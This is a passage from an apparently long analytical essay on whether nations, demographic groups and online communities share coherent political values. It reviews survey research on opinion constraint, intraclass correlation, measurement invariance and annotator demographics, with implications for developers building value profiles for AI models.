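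The choice of statements also affects the measured constraint. The tool's developers favoured statements that divided the parties and that few people answered with "don't know", which should raise constraint. But they also chose concrete policies over general principles, and Belgians' broader values could be more closely connected than their views on the retirement age or the sale of petrol cars.

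### Economic and cultural views around the world

Studies of broader values often find more structure, but it rarely matches the American package. In Britain, a 1996 study by Geoffrey Evans, Anthony Heath and Mansur Lalljee found two stable but unrelated dimensions, one about economic equality and one about personal freedom, so a person's views on equality did not predict their views on freedom. In the Netherlands, Cees Middendorp found in 1978 that members of parliament differed along a single progressive–conservative line, while the public had separate economic and non-economic dimensions. More recently, Anna-Sophie Kurella and Milena Rapp found between three and five dimensions in Western European countries. Canadian studies have reached different conclusions about whether constraint is high, low or rising.

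Ariel Malka, Yphtach Lelkes and Christopher Soto made the broadest comparison, using surveys from nearly 100 countries between 1989 and 2014. As Mongrain and Walgrave summarize it, a single left–right dimension was fairly rare. Economic and cultural views formed separate dimensions, and the correlation between them was often negative. Where it was negative, people who wanted the government to do more about inequality were more likely than others to hold conservative views on subjects such as abortion.

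This matters when a developer fills gaps in a group's profile. Suppose the developer knows that the group favours economic redistribution and assumes, from American politics, that the members who favour it most also support abortion rights. That assumption is useless if the two views are unrelated, and worse than guessing at random if they are negatively correlated.

Constraint can also fall, so other countries won't necessarily follow the American pattern. Hare cites research on Britain, where the main parties moved closer together from the 1990s and voters' opinions became less closely tied to party. Freeder and colleagues had also found that the share of British people with stable opinions fell as the parties became more alike. Both changes fit Converse's theory.

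### Who comes closest to a package of views?

Politicians and activists have the most connected opinions in nearly every comparison. Benjamin Lauderdale, Chris Hanretty and Nick Vivyan estimated that a single ideological dimension explained about 55% of the variation in American state legislators' policy opinions, but only about 15% of the variation in the public's.

Among ordinary citizens, Americans since 2012 who follow politics and know where the parties stand probably come closest to having the coherent values that community-level alignment relies on. An online forum for committed Democrats or Republicans might consist largely of such people. A developer who knew its members' views on health insurance and climate change could reasonably guess their views on guns, but not on trade, where the parties' positions are less distinct.

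For American party supporters as a whole, such guesses are much less reliable. At a correlation of 0.54, which was typical between party and opinions on social welfare in 2020, about 68% of people would be on the side of the midpoint expected from their party, compared with about 56% in 1984. Despite this large increase, nearly a third of people would still be on the other side, on issues that are central to the dispute between the parties.

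In Belgium, people's views on different immigration issues may tend to go together, but there is little sign that their political views in general do. A model that matches Belgians' answers about mosques could probably predict their views on integration tests, but it would have little basis for predicting their views on pensions.

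## Do weak correlations between issues hide other kinds of structure?

Mongrain and Walgrave in Belgium and Baldassarri and Gelman in the United States found an average correlation of about 0.15 between opinions. Three different kinds of public could produce this result. People's answers may be so noisy that even closely connected opinions look almost unrelated. People may instead have firm opinions but combine them in their own ways. Or the public may consist of subgroups that each connect the issues differently, so that the connections cancel out when a researcher pools the subgroups.

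To see how they cancel out, suppose we ask 200 people whether they support income redistribution and abortion rights. The numbers are invented.

| People who support | Subgroup 1 | Subgroup 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| both policies | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| only redistribution | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| only abortion rights | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| neither policy | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correlation between the two answers | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.00 |

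We can guess a person's view on abortion correctly 80% of the time if we know their subgroup and their view on redistribution, but no better than chance if we have only the last column.

The last column would look the same if all 200 people answered at random. A second interview would reveal random answering, because only about 50 people would repeat both answers. But it wouldn't distinguish subgroups from personal combinations. We can always split the people in the last column into 100 whose two answers match and 100 whose answers don't, which gives correlations of 1 and −1 even if the two opinions are unrelated. Subgroups explain something only if the same split also works for other issues or corresponds to something else about people, such as their religion.

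### Stable but personal combinations

*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) estimates how much of the variation in opinion is noise and how much is personal. It uses a survey by the political scientist David Broockman, who asked Americans the same thirteen policy questions in January and late February 2014. The answer options ran from far left to far right, with existing policy in the middle. Of the 1,137 participants, 513 answered both times.

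Lauderdale and colleagues assume that behind person *i*'s answer to question *j* at time *t* lies a position on a continuous scale:

$$y^*_{ijt} = \beta_j\theta_i + \nu_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here *θ* is the person's place on a single ideological dimension, and *β* is how strongly answers to the question depend on it. The second term, *ν*, is the person's lasting departure from what their ideology predicts on that issue. The last term, *ε*, is whatever differs between the two interviews. The model assumes the three terms are independent, so the total variance is the sum of a share from each.

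| Share of variation in answers | Everyone | Less knowledgeable half | More knowledgeable half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ideological dimension | 14% | 12% | 23% |
| Lasting but personal | 42% | 37% | 39% |
| Unstable | 45% | 51% | 38% |

In this model, two issues with these average shares correlate at 0.14, close to the 0.15 found in other studies. Without the unstable part, the correlation would rise to 0.14/0.56, or 0.25. Noise therefore hides some constraint, but three quarters of the lasting variation is still unrelated to the common dimension.

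An opinion can be firm without being ideological. Views on marijuana and immigration were among the most stable, but a person's general ideology predicted almost nothing about them. Views on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people, depended most on ideology. Answers about trade unions were unstable and unrelated to ideology, so many people may have had no real preference on that issue.

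Broockman had also surveyed state legislators, but only once. To compare them with the public, Lauderdale and colleagues used only the public's first interview and the questions both groups had answered. This produced the last section's estimates of 55% for legislators and 15% for the public. With only one interview per legislator, they couldn't tell how much of the legislators' remaining 45% was noise.

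The personal share probably includes some structure that people share. Adding a second ideological dimension raised the share that ideology explained from 14% to 24%, without reducing the instability. Broockman also asked only one question on most subjects. If a person's views on several immigration policies fit together, as they tended to in Belgium, a survey with one immigration question would count them as personal. If a person misread a question the same way twice, their answer would also be counted as personal, because it would look like a firm opinion.

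Differences between subgroups can also inflate the personal share. When Lauderdale and colleagues fitted separate ideological dimensions to the less and more knowledgeable halves of the sample, ideology explained an average of 17.5% of the variation within each half, compared with 14% when everyone shared one dimension. The two dimensions also differed. Opinions on guns and unions were the best predictors of other opinions for less knowledgeable people, but among the worst for more knowledgeable people.

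The same three researchers later studied British panel data for a book, *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026). They found that some voters follow an ideology and others have unstable opinions or copy them from a party, but that meaningful personal combinations of opinions are also widespread and affect how people vote.

### Subgroups with their own logic

Baldassarri and Goldberg (2014, *Neither Ideologues nor Agnostics*) used surveys from 1984 to 2004 to look for Americans who connect the issues differently. Their method, relational class analysis, groups people whose answers follow a similar pattern, even if they disagree with each other.

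To apply it, we code each answer from 0 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. For any two issues, *d* is the difference between a person's two answers. The similarity of persons *i* and *j* across *K* issues is then

$$R_{ij} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{\text{pairs of issues}} \lambda\,\bigl(1 - \bigl|\,|d_i| - |d_j|\,\bigr|\bigr)$$

where *λ* is −1 if the two people's differences point in opposite directions and 1 otherwise. With only two issues, a person who is liberal on both and a person who is conservative on both have a similarity of 1, although they disagree about everything. They share the idea that the two issues go together. Someone who is liberal only on economics and someone who is liberal only on abortion have a similarity of −1, because one has the other's pattern in reverse. A person with matching answers and a person with mixed answers have a similarity of 0. The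 method drops similarities that could easily be due to chance, ignores the signs of the rest, and divides people into classes whose members resemble each other.

Baldassarri and Goldberg found three classes of people. *Ideologues* follow the familiar liberal or conservative package. *Alternatives* are liberal on moral issues and conservative on economic ones, or the other way round. *Agnostics* have only weakly connected opinions. In the pooled data, the correlations among the alternatives partly cancel out those among the ideologues, much as subgroup 2 cancels out subgroup 1 in the invented example.

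Over the twenty years, the ideologues' opinions became more closely aligned, while the alternatives moved away from both parties' programmes. Yet Baldassarri and Goldberg found that alternatives often resolved the conflict between their views in favour of the Republicans. An article from Goldberg's employer, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014), explains that rich and secular alternatives put their economic views first, while poor and religious ones put their moral views first. In both cases, the views they put first were likely to be their conservative ones.

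Sorting people by their answers can produce classes even when none exist, as in the invented example. Using many issues reduces this risk, since a pattern has to recur across them, but doesn't remove it. The link with income and religion is better evidence that alternatives exist as a group, because the method didn't use either to sort people.

In *Belief Network Analysis* (2017), Andrei Boutyline and Stephen Vaisey disputed the idea that different groups organize their attitudes by separate logics. They treated attitudes as points in a network, linked more strongly the more they correlate, and called an attitude central if many of the shortest routes between other attitudes run through it. In American data from 2000, the most central attitude was whether people called themselves liberal or conservative. They then compared 44 demographic subgroups and also used the answers themselves to look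 for classes of respondents. Some groups' opinions were much more closely connected than others', but the same kinds of opinion went together in all of them.

The two results are hard to reconcile fully. Alternatives might be spread across many demographic groups and outnumbered in each, which would explain the comparison of the 44 subgroups but not why the second search failed to find them. The comparison of demographic groups is more relevant for a developer who defines groups by age, income or religion. It suggests that one map of which American opinions go together could work for most such groups if the developer adjusts the strength of the connections. Groups in other countries may need a different map, since economic and cultural views are often negatively correlated there.

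### Mapping one person's beliefs

A network of correlations describes a population, but it may not match how any individual in it connects their opinions. In *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems*, Cassario and Brandt (2024) therefore asked people about the connections directly. In four studies, each with between 387 and 1,156 Americans, participants saw pairs of attitudes and answered questions such as how likely they would be to support gun rights if they supported military spending. Each person's answers form their own network, in which the most central attitude has the strongest average connection to the rest.

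Attitudes to the Democratic and Republican parties were the most central on average. For about a third of participants, something else was most central, with no single issue standing out. In one person's network, the Democratic Party was strongly linked to various issues, while in another's, equality was. The fourth study included equality, liberty and tradition, which are closer to the contents of a value profile than policies are. These values were no more central than the policy issues, so there is little sign here that people derive their policy views from a few general values.

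The maps also seem to help predict how stable an attitude will be. Central attitudes were more stable over the following weeks than peripheral ones. People who knew more about politics had more densely connected networks, but it was unclear whether people with denser networks had more stable opinions overall.

One weakness is that participants may report which opinions usually go together in society instead of how their own are connected. In the first three studies, some participants described the beliefs of an unspecified other person. The measure worked equally well for them and for the rest, so Cassario and Brandt combined the answers. That equal performance suggests that the task partly measures common knowledge about politics.

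### Does changing one opinion move the others?

If a person's opinions depend on each other, changing one should change others. Coppock and Green, in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, tested this with newspaper opinion pieces. Each participant read either no article or one of four libertarian articles, which respectively attacked railway subsidies, graduated income tax, government health care for veterans, and financial regulation. Everyone then answered four questions on each of the four subjects. All the articles criticized government waste or interference, so a reader who took that general lesson from one should also have become more libertarian on the other subjects.

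The experiment ran on two online samples of ordinary Americans and on 2,181 congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance.

| Sample | Average correlation across subjects | Effect on the article's own subject | Effect on the other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online sample 1 (3,001 people) | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| Online sample 2 (2,524 people) | 0.00 | 0.245 | −0.02 |
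| Elite sample (2,181 people) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The table gives effects in standard deviations. The articles changed people's minds about their own subjects, and some of the change lasted at least a month. Across all three samples, the effect on other subjects was 1.4% of the direct effect, and follow-up interviews found no delayed adjustment. The result for elites is less certain than it appears in the table. Because the articles moved elites less, the data are compatible with an effect on other subjects of up to about a quarter of the direct effect.

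People might also reasonably learn that veterans wait too long for a doctor without changing their minds about banks. Coppock and Green therefore tried more closely related questions. They asked participants how much they agreed that employers should be free to turn away gay and lesbian job applicants. For a randomly chosen group, the statement covered only employers with strong religious beliefs. Mentioning religion raised agreement by more than 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. But it did not make people more willing to let officials with religious objections refuse marriage licences to same-sex couples, even though the same principle applies. In a larger repeat of the experiment, it made them slightly less willing.

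In another test, graphs that made the rise in American income inequality look steep added 23 to 26 percentage points to the share of people who believed that inequality had risen. Belief that the economic system is fair fell by only 0.18 standard deviations in the original study and 0.07 in the replication, and neither drop was clearly different from zero.

These experiments may have missed connections between some people's opinions, because the people whose opinions are most tightly connected may be the hardest to persuade. In that case, the experiments mostly measured everyone else. Coppock and Green concede this, though it is a less convincing explanation for the inequality graph experiment, because the graphs changed so many people's beliefs. The two also cite an exception, a study by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights also affected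 opinions on gay rights.

If elites don't adjust one opinion to fit another, their opinions must correlate for some other reason. Coppock and Green suggest that other people pressure them to be consistent. In a survey, they identified people who contradicted themselves, for example by wanting a smaller government but more spending on education, and pointed out the contradiction to a random half of them. Those told who preferred smaller government then supported less spending in five *other* areas, by 0.15 to 0.17 points on a scale from −1 to 1. Politicians hear such criticism constantly from party leaders, interest groups and commentators, while most voters rarely do. Even if the respondents only wanted to avoid a second correction, social pressure would still have made them more consistent.

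### Knowing what the group expects

Social pressure can work only if people know what others expect of them. Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup (2023), in *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, measured this knowledge separately from people's own opinions. They surveyed 961 self-described liberals and conservatives in the United States on sixteen issues. Participants gave their own view on each issue and rated how much others on their side would approve of them voting for a candidate who supported the policy. About half the participants could earn two dollars by matching the most common answer on their side, which gave them a reason to report the norm rather than their own wishes.

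On most issues, a majority on each side agreed about what their side expected. A single liberal–conservative factor explained 52% of the variation in these expectations, but only 37% of the variation in people's own opinions. Part of this gap is unsurprising because liberals were describing liberal norms and conservatives were describing conservative ones. Anyone who knew their side's norms would give consistent answers, whatever they believed themselves.

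Nearly everyone disagreed with their own side's norm on at least one issue. The average liberal knew the norm and rejected it in 37% of these disagreements, and the average conservative in 39%. In the rest, people didn't know the norm. Weak constraint is therefore not always a sign of ignorance. For example, half of the conservatives who disagreed with their side on restricting immigration knew that they were doing so.

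People who identified strongly as liberal or conservative were more consistent, mainly because they went against norms they knew less often. To test whether norms also *cause* consistency, Groenendyk and colleagues asked half of the participants about norms before asking for their own opinions. Answering the norm questions first moved participants' opinions closer to what they thought their side expected, by 0.28 points on an eleven-point scale among liberals and 0.22 among conservatives, each about a quarter of the usual spread between people. Among those with no ideological label, who answered about a group they didn't belong to, the order of the questions made no clear difference.

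Group norms would explain how opinions can correlate without depending on each other. A conservative may oppose both gun control and higher taxes because other conservatives expect it, and changing their mind about taxes would then give them no reason to reconsider guns. But norms can't account for a whole profile. Conservatives didn't agree on what their side expected them to think about spending on health care or childcare. Liberals and conservatives both expected their own side to approve of education spending, although researchers usually assume that the two sides differ on it.

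### Feelings about social groups

People may also connect policies through their feelings about whoever stands to gain or lose. This requires much less political knowledge than holding an ideology. Someone who dislikes immigrants can oppose new mosques, family reunification and welfare for refugees without knowing any party's programme.

This would explain why the strongest links in Converse's data were between questions about Black Americans, and those in most of the Belgian questionnaires were between questions about immigration. Similar wording probably contributes, because questions on the same subject tend to be phrased alike. But Mongrain and Walgrave also had several questions on the environment, welfare and the economy, and answers to those were much less closely linked.

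Experiments give mixed evidence on whether feelings about groups link people's opinions. The doorstep conversations about transgender people changed opinions about a related group's rights, which is consistent with such a link. But in a field experiment by Henning Finseraas and Andreas Kotsadam, contact with immigrants reduced negative stereotypes without changing opinions on immigration or immigrants' welfare rights. Feelings about a group may influence people's policy views more when those views first form than afterward.

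Political parties are social groups too, so their central place in most of Cassario and Brandt's networks may be another example of this. Dislike of the other party could link opinions on unrelated subjects.

### What a group profile could keep

A group profile can record where a group stands on a common dimension, but this covers only part of how people differ. In Lauderdale and colleagues' data, a person's exact position on one dimension accounts for about a quarter of the lasting variation in their opinions, and positions on two dimensions account for a little under half. To learn most of the rest, a developer would have to ask each person about each issue. Averaging over a group loses each person's particular combination of opinions, however the group is chosen, unless its members happen to share that combination.

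Subgroups are easier to preserve, but splitting the data by subgroup isn't enough. In the invented example, half of each subgroup supports each policy, so the two subgroups' profiles would differ only if they also included which opinions people tend to hold together.

Norms are the easiest to capture, because more members recognize them than endorse them. A developer could ask conservatives what other conservatives expect of them and get a fairly coherent profile. A model trained on that profile could sound like a good conservative, but it would misrepresent the views of the many members who know the norms and reject them.

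Coppock and Green's experiments also bear on how to update a profile, because opinions on different issues didn't move together in them. If new survey data show that a group has turned against bank regulation, a developer shouldn't make the profile's views on taxes and public health care more libertarian until the group has been asked about those issues too.

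## How much do members of the same nation or demographic group agree?

Even if each person's opinions were stable and closely connected, a nation's profile would fit its people only if they agreed with each other. The nation would also have to differ from others, or one profile could serve them all. Researchers study both conditions by dividing the variation in people's answers into differences between groups and differences within them.

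The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the variation that lies between groups. If *σ*²_B is the variance of the groups' averages, and *σ*²_W is the variance of members' answers around their own group's average, then

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2}$$

Suppose two equally large groups have an ICC of 0.10, and the answers in each follow a bell curve with the same spread. If we set the total variance to 1, the groups' averages lie √0.10, or 0.32, above and below the overall average, which puts them 0.63 apart. The standard deviation within each group is √0.90, or 0.95. The gap is therefore 0.67 of these standard deviations, a measure known as Cohen's *d*. In general, for two equal groups,

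$$d = 2\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{ICC}}{1-\mathrm{ICC}}}$$

The two curves then share 2Φ(−*d*/2) of their area, or 74%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A random member of the group with the higher average outscores a random member of the other group with probability Φ(*d*/√2), or 68%.

| ICC | Gap between averages (*d*) | Overlap of the two groups | Chance that a random member of the higher group scores higher |
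|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 92% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 82% | 63% |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 74% | 68% |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 62% | 76% |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 32% | 92% |

The ICC can be low even when members of a nation agree with each other. If nearly everyone in the world thinks kindness is important, people agree about it with foreigners as much as with members of their own nation. A national profile that mentions kindness would then be accurate but wouldn't distinguish that nation from others.

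### Values within and between countries

People in the same country often differ on many of the basic values in Schwartz's theory. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) analysed three data sets that measured values in different ways. One covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, and the others were representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. On average, a person's country accounted for only 2 to 12% of the variation in values, according to *Human values and value instantiations* (Hanel, 2016).

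Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence. Only conformity values showed the pattern one would expect if each nation had its own shared culture.

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) gives a larger, much-cited estimate based on 558 studies. The studies used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's four dimensions of culture, which include individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. Between 16 and 21% of the variation lay between countries. Taras, Steel and Kirkman concluded that about 80% lies within countries and that country is a poor stand-in for culture.

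But each data point in their analysis was the average of a sample, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Suppose country explains 5% of the variation between individuals, and every study surveys 100 randomly chosen people. Averaging reduces the variance within countries from 0.95 to 0.0095, so country would explain 84% of the variation between sample averages. The actual figure of 16 to 21% means that samples from the same country differed a great deal, perhaps because some studies surveyed students and others managers. That figure doesn't measure how much individuals differ. Hofstede's own figure for individual answers, which Taras and colleagues also report, was 4.2%.

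The same problem affects the comparison of country with other ways of grouping people. Occupation explained about half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power, although it had only seven categories, while age and gender explained almost nothing. But half of the variation between sample averages may be a small part of the variation between people. A country's economic freedom also explained nearly half of the variation between averages. Everyone in a country has the same economic freedom score in a given period, so the score can't explain more than country does unless it changes over time or the two calculations use different data. The result is therefore weak evidence that economic conditions define cultures better than borders do.

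*A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) used individual answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries to calculate how much each pair of groups overlapped on 22 measures, including Schwartz's ten values, moral attitudes and trust.

| Groups compared | Average overlap | Measure with the lowest overlap between any two groups | Lowest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 countries | 84% | sexual morality | 6% |
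| 7 religious denominations | 90% | acceptance of domestic violence | 66% |
| 10 income groups | 96% | left–right position | 79% |
| 9 levels of education | 96% | sexual morality | 74% |
| 10 age groups | 96% | importance of an exciting life | 65% |
| women and men | 97% | importance of an exciting life | 90% |

Countries differed more than any other kind of group, with an average gap between two countries of *d* = 0.39. If countries' averages follow a bell curve, this corresponds to an ICC of about 0.11, near the top of the range for Fischer and Schwartz's data.

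Some of these averages understate the differences a developer might find between groups. The ten age groups include adjacent ones, whose members can be born only a few years apart and would not be expected to differ much. The age, income and education groups also combine people from all 60 countries, so a gap between young and old in one country can partly cancel an opposite gap in another.

Random error in the answers also increases the overlap, because it widens the spread within each group but barely affects the averages of large groups. Dividing the observed ICC by the reliability gives the ICC for lasting differences between people. With a reliability of 0.5, an observed ICC of 0.10 becomes 0.20, and the overlap of two equal groups falls from 74% to 62%. Better questions would make nations look more distinct, but most of the variation would still be within them.

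### When small shares make a large difference

Countries differ mainly on a few subjects, above all sexual morality. Hanel and colleagues combined answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, to questions about whether abortion, homosexuality and similar matters are ever justifiable. The average was 1.63 in Pakistan and 6.69 in the Netherlands. On these questions, a national profile would give a model a lot of information about the people of either country. Acceptance of domestic violence also varied widely. In 28 countries, at least half of respondents gave the lowest answer or one very close to it, while the average in Rwanda was 4.50.

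Even a modest ICC leaves room for large gaps between particular countries. If 60 countries have an ICC of 0.10 and their averages follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest should be about 1.5 standard deviations apart, with only 44% overlap between their answers. For trust in science, the average gap between two countries was 0.31 standard deviations, but India and Libya were 1.60 apart, with 42% overlap. Yet people in both countries trusted science on the whole, with averages of 6.05 and 8.92 out of 10. A developer would have to decide whether that difference matters for the questions users ask.

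Small differences in averages can also reverse a majority. If a yes-or-no question evenly divides the combined members of the earlier two groups with an ICC of 0.10, about 63% of one group will say yes, compared with 37% of the other. A profile that recorded only the majority answers would give the two groups opposite views, although they overlap by 74%. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020) proposes describing a culture by how many of its members hold particular priorities, instead of by its average member, which would preserve this overlap.

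Value differences between groups may matter politically even when they predict little about individuals. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017), in *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, used surveys from 76 countries to compare ethnic groups within each country. Ethnicity helped to predict people's values, but only about 1 to 2% of the variation in cultural norms lay between ethnic groups. Nevertheless, countries where culture divided more along ethnic lines had more civil conflict, lower incomes and poorer public services, according to a ProMarket article about the research. These are correlations, so conflict may have caused the cultural divisions rather than resulted from them. Either way, a model that treated the groups as interchangeable because they overlap by about 90% could miss the disagreements that matter most to them.

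Abstract questions may also hide differences in what people take a value to mean in practice. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and Britain to describe situations in which particular values mattered. People in different countries often thought of different behaviour, though answers also varied widely within each country. The paper also cites evidence that Turkish people value equality as much as other Europeans do, but support gender equality less. In Turkey, people who valued equality more were slightly less likely to support gender equality. A model would therefore be wrong to infer support for gender equality from a profile that correctly listed equality among Turkish values.

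### Does a question work the same way in every country?

The Turkish example raises a problem for all comparisons of national averages, because people may give the same answer and mean different things by it. A question has *measurement invariance* if it works the same way in every group. Suppose person *i* in group *g* holds a value to the degree *θ*, and their answer to item *j* is

$$x_{ijg} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\theta_i + e_{ijg}$$

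Here *λ* is how strongly the answer depends on the value, *τ* is the average answer of people whose *θ* is zero, and *e* is error. If *λ* is the same in two groups, researchers can compare how the value relates to other things in each. To compare the groups' averages, they also need *τ* to be the same. For example, two nations may value obedience equally, but the word for it in one language may also suggest servility. Speakers of that language will give lower answers, and the survey will show a difference in values that doesn't exist. A difference in *τ* can also hide a real difference in values.

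A group value profile consists largely of averages, so it depends on the stricter condition, which is hard to meet. The European Social Survey has measured Schwartz's ten values with 21 questions since 2002. Researchers who tested these questions found that they could compare countries on how values relate to other variables, but perhaps not on their national averages.

The sharpest dispute concerns indices from the World Values Survey. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the survey to place countries on two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. Zhang and colleagues used the same dimensions to design the chatbot replies in their study of five countries. *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey* (Alemán and Woods, 2016) tested the dimensions for invariance, meaning whether the survey measures them the same way in each country, and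 concluded that the scores are not comparable across the full range of countries. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) found similar faults in Welzel's newer index, which combines support for personal autonomy, gender equality, free choice in matters such as abortion, and a say in politics.

Welzel, Inglehart and two colleagues replied in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021) that items can fail the test simply because answer scales have ends. If 50% of people in a country accept divorce and 50% accept abortion, the correlation between the two answers can be as high as 1. In a country where 50% accept divorce but only 5% accept abortion, it can't exceed 0.23, even if everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce. The items can therefore be less closely related in the second country even when people in both countries understand the questions.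 Large differences in averages, like those between Pakistan and the Netherlands, make this likely. Welzel and colleagues also argued that national averages relate to other features of countries as theory predicts, which is a claim about nations and not about the individuals in them.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), Bart Meuleman and colleagues replied that statistical methods designed for ordered answer options can handle answers at the ends of the scale. They also disputed the claim that successful predictions make invariance testing unnecessary.

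Welzel and colleagues make a good case that failing the test doesn't prove people misunderstood the questions, but that doesn't mean the averages are comparable. No plausible fault in translation could account for a gap of five points out of ten on abortion and homosexuality. The typical gap between two countries, however, is only about 0.4 standard deviations, and a slightly stronger word in one language could produce a good part of it. A developer can therefore trust the largest differences between national profiles more than the small ones, which are the majority.

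### Judgments collected for AI systems

Developers also pay raters, known as annotators, to make judgments such as whether a comment is toxic. If demographic groups had distinct standards, a rater's age, gender or education should help predict those judgments.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether annotators' demographic groups help predict how they label comments. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is true of its members. The researchers started with a model that learned from each annotator's own labels to predict how that person would label a comment. They then added components shared by all annotators from the same demographic group, but these did not significantly improve the predictions. This shows that group membership adds little once a model has examples of a person's own judgments, though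 it doesn't rule out differences between groups.

Hu and Collier (2024) found in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* that information such as demographics accounted for less than 10% of the variation in annotators' answers across existing data sets of subjective judgments about text. Even at 10%, this information would reduce the typical error in predicting someone's answer by only about 5%, since √0.90 is about 0.95.

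In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and colleagues trained language models on five such tasks and gave them the annotators' demographic attributes. Training improved the predictions, but mainly because the models learned the habits of individual annotators. A long list of attributes can identify a single person. If only one annotator in the data is a 62-year-old woman with a doctorate, a model can memorize her answers without learning anything about older women or people with doctorates. Developers could easily mistake such an improvement for evidence that demographic groups have coherent values.

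Data on chatbot replies may understate group differences, because annotators can express a value preference only if the replies differ on that value. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models write sets of four replies to everyday requests. In 60 to 80% of cases, none of the four leaned towards traditional values, or none leaned towards survival values. When no reply leans traditional, someone with traditional values has to choose on other grounds, such as length or clarity, and demographic groups may hardly differ on those. Zhang and colleagues found a wide range of preferences within each country in a separate survey, for which they had curated model replies by hand to cover both sides.

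Dividing people more finely to get more coherent groups leaves fewer respondents in each one, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. Suppose a developer splits a survey of 1,000 people into 50 groups of 20 by age, gender, education and region, and the true ICC is 0.02. With total variance scaled to 1, the groups' true averages have a variance of 0.02, and sampling error adds 0.98/20, or 0.049. About 70% of the apparent variation between the groups would be chance, and a model trained on their profiles would mostly learn differences that don't exist. Wu and Bodhwani think demographic labels are best suited to defining whom a model should represent and checking how well it does so, not to assuming that a group has one viewpoint.

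### Groups that people choose

One might expect more agreement in groups people choose, such as forums and political parties, than in groups they are assigned to, such as age groups and nations. People can leave a forum or party when they disagree with it, but they can't choose their age, and few choose their nationality.

*The Cultural Divide* (Desmet and Wacziarg, 2021) used the General Social Survey to track differences in values between groups of Americans from 1972 to 2018. It divided people in eleven ways, including by gender, ethnic origin, income, religion and region. The differences between groups were extremely small throughout, but those based on religion and political orientation grew. Some of this growth may come from people moving to groups that suit their opinions, rather than from groups changing their members' minds, because political orientation is largely a matter of choice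 and many people change or abandon the religion they grew up with.

People may also feel closer in values to those they have chosen. In *Roles of values in the risk factors of passive suicide ideation*, young adults in the United States and Japan rated how well their own values matched those of other people. Americans gave an average of 5.47 for their friends, 5.20 for their family and 3.88 for their country. The Japanese averages for the same groups differed much less, at 4.62, 4.59 and 4.39. These ratings measure perceived agreement, and people may overestimate how much their friends agree with them. A group of friends is also far smaller and more carefully chosen than an online community. In the Reddit survey by Weld and colleagues, members' agreement about what mattered in their own forum was only somewhat higher than chance.

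People who choose a group for its position on one issue tend to agree much more than the general population on that issue, but barely more on issues weakly correlated with it. Suppose opinions on gun control follow a bell curve, and a forum consists of the fifth of the population who support it most strongly. The standard deviation of members' opinions on gun control is then 47% of the whole population's. Suppose opinions on a second issue have a correlation of 0.15 with opinions on gun control, which is the average correlation between opinions in several of the studies above. The forum's average on that issue is 0.21 standard deviations above the population's, and the standard deviation of its members' opinions is 99% of the population's.

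Even if the correlation were 0.6, similar to those between Abramowitz's policy scales in 2020, members' opinions on the second issue would be 85% as spread out as everyone else's, although their average would be 0.84 standard deviations higher. A developer could describe with some confidence what members of such a forum think about gun control. On the other issue, members would lean clearly to one side but still disagree with each other nearly as much as strangers do. Members of a cycling forum, who join because of an interest and not an opinion, may not agree unusually often on any political issue.

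## Can a group have a coherent profile when its members do not?

A group's percentages can hold steady and fit together even when its members change their answers, connect their opinions loosely and disagree with each other. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) makes the best case for this. Page and Shapiro collected American surveys from 1935 to the late 1980s and found 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once. On 58% of these, public opinion never moved by as much as six percentage points, roughly the smallest change they could confidently distinguish from sampling error. Nearly half of the 556 larger changes were under ten points. Opinion seldom swung back and forth, and most changes had an understandable cause. For example, fewer Americans wanted to spend money on the space programme during recessions.

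Page and Shapiro think this steadiness comes from two kinds of cancelling. Random errors push some answers up and others down, so they largely disappear from the average. People's temporary changes of mind also go in opposite directions and cancel, leaving the lasting tendency of opinion.

They also argue that majority opinions on different issues usually fit together, as if they belonged to "a single, reasonably well informed and intelligent individual". They concede that this is hard to demonstrate with numbers. If they are right, a developer could write a coherent profile of a group whose members have no coherent views of their own.

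### What a steady figure can hide

Suppose that 80% of a group have no opinion on a proposal and answer at random, as in Converse's black and white model. The other 20% have firm opinions and split 70 to 30 in favour. Total support is then

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.54$$

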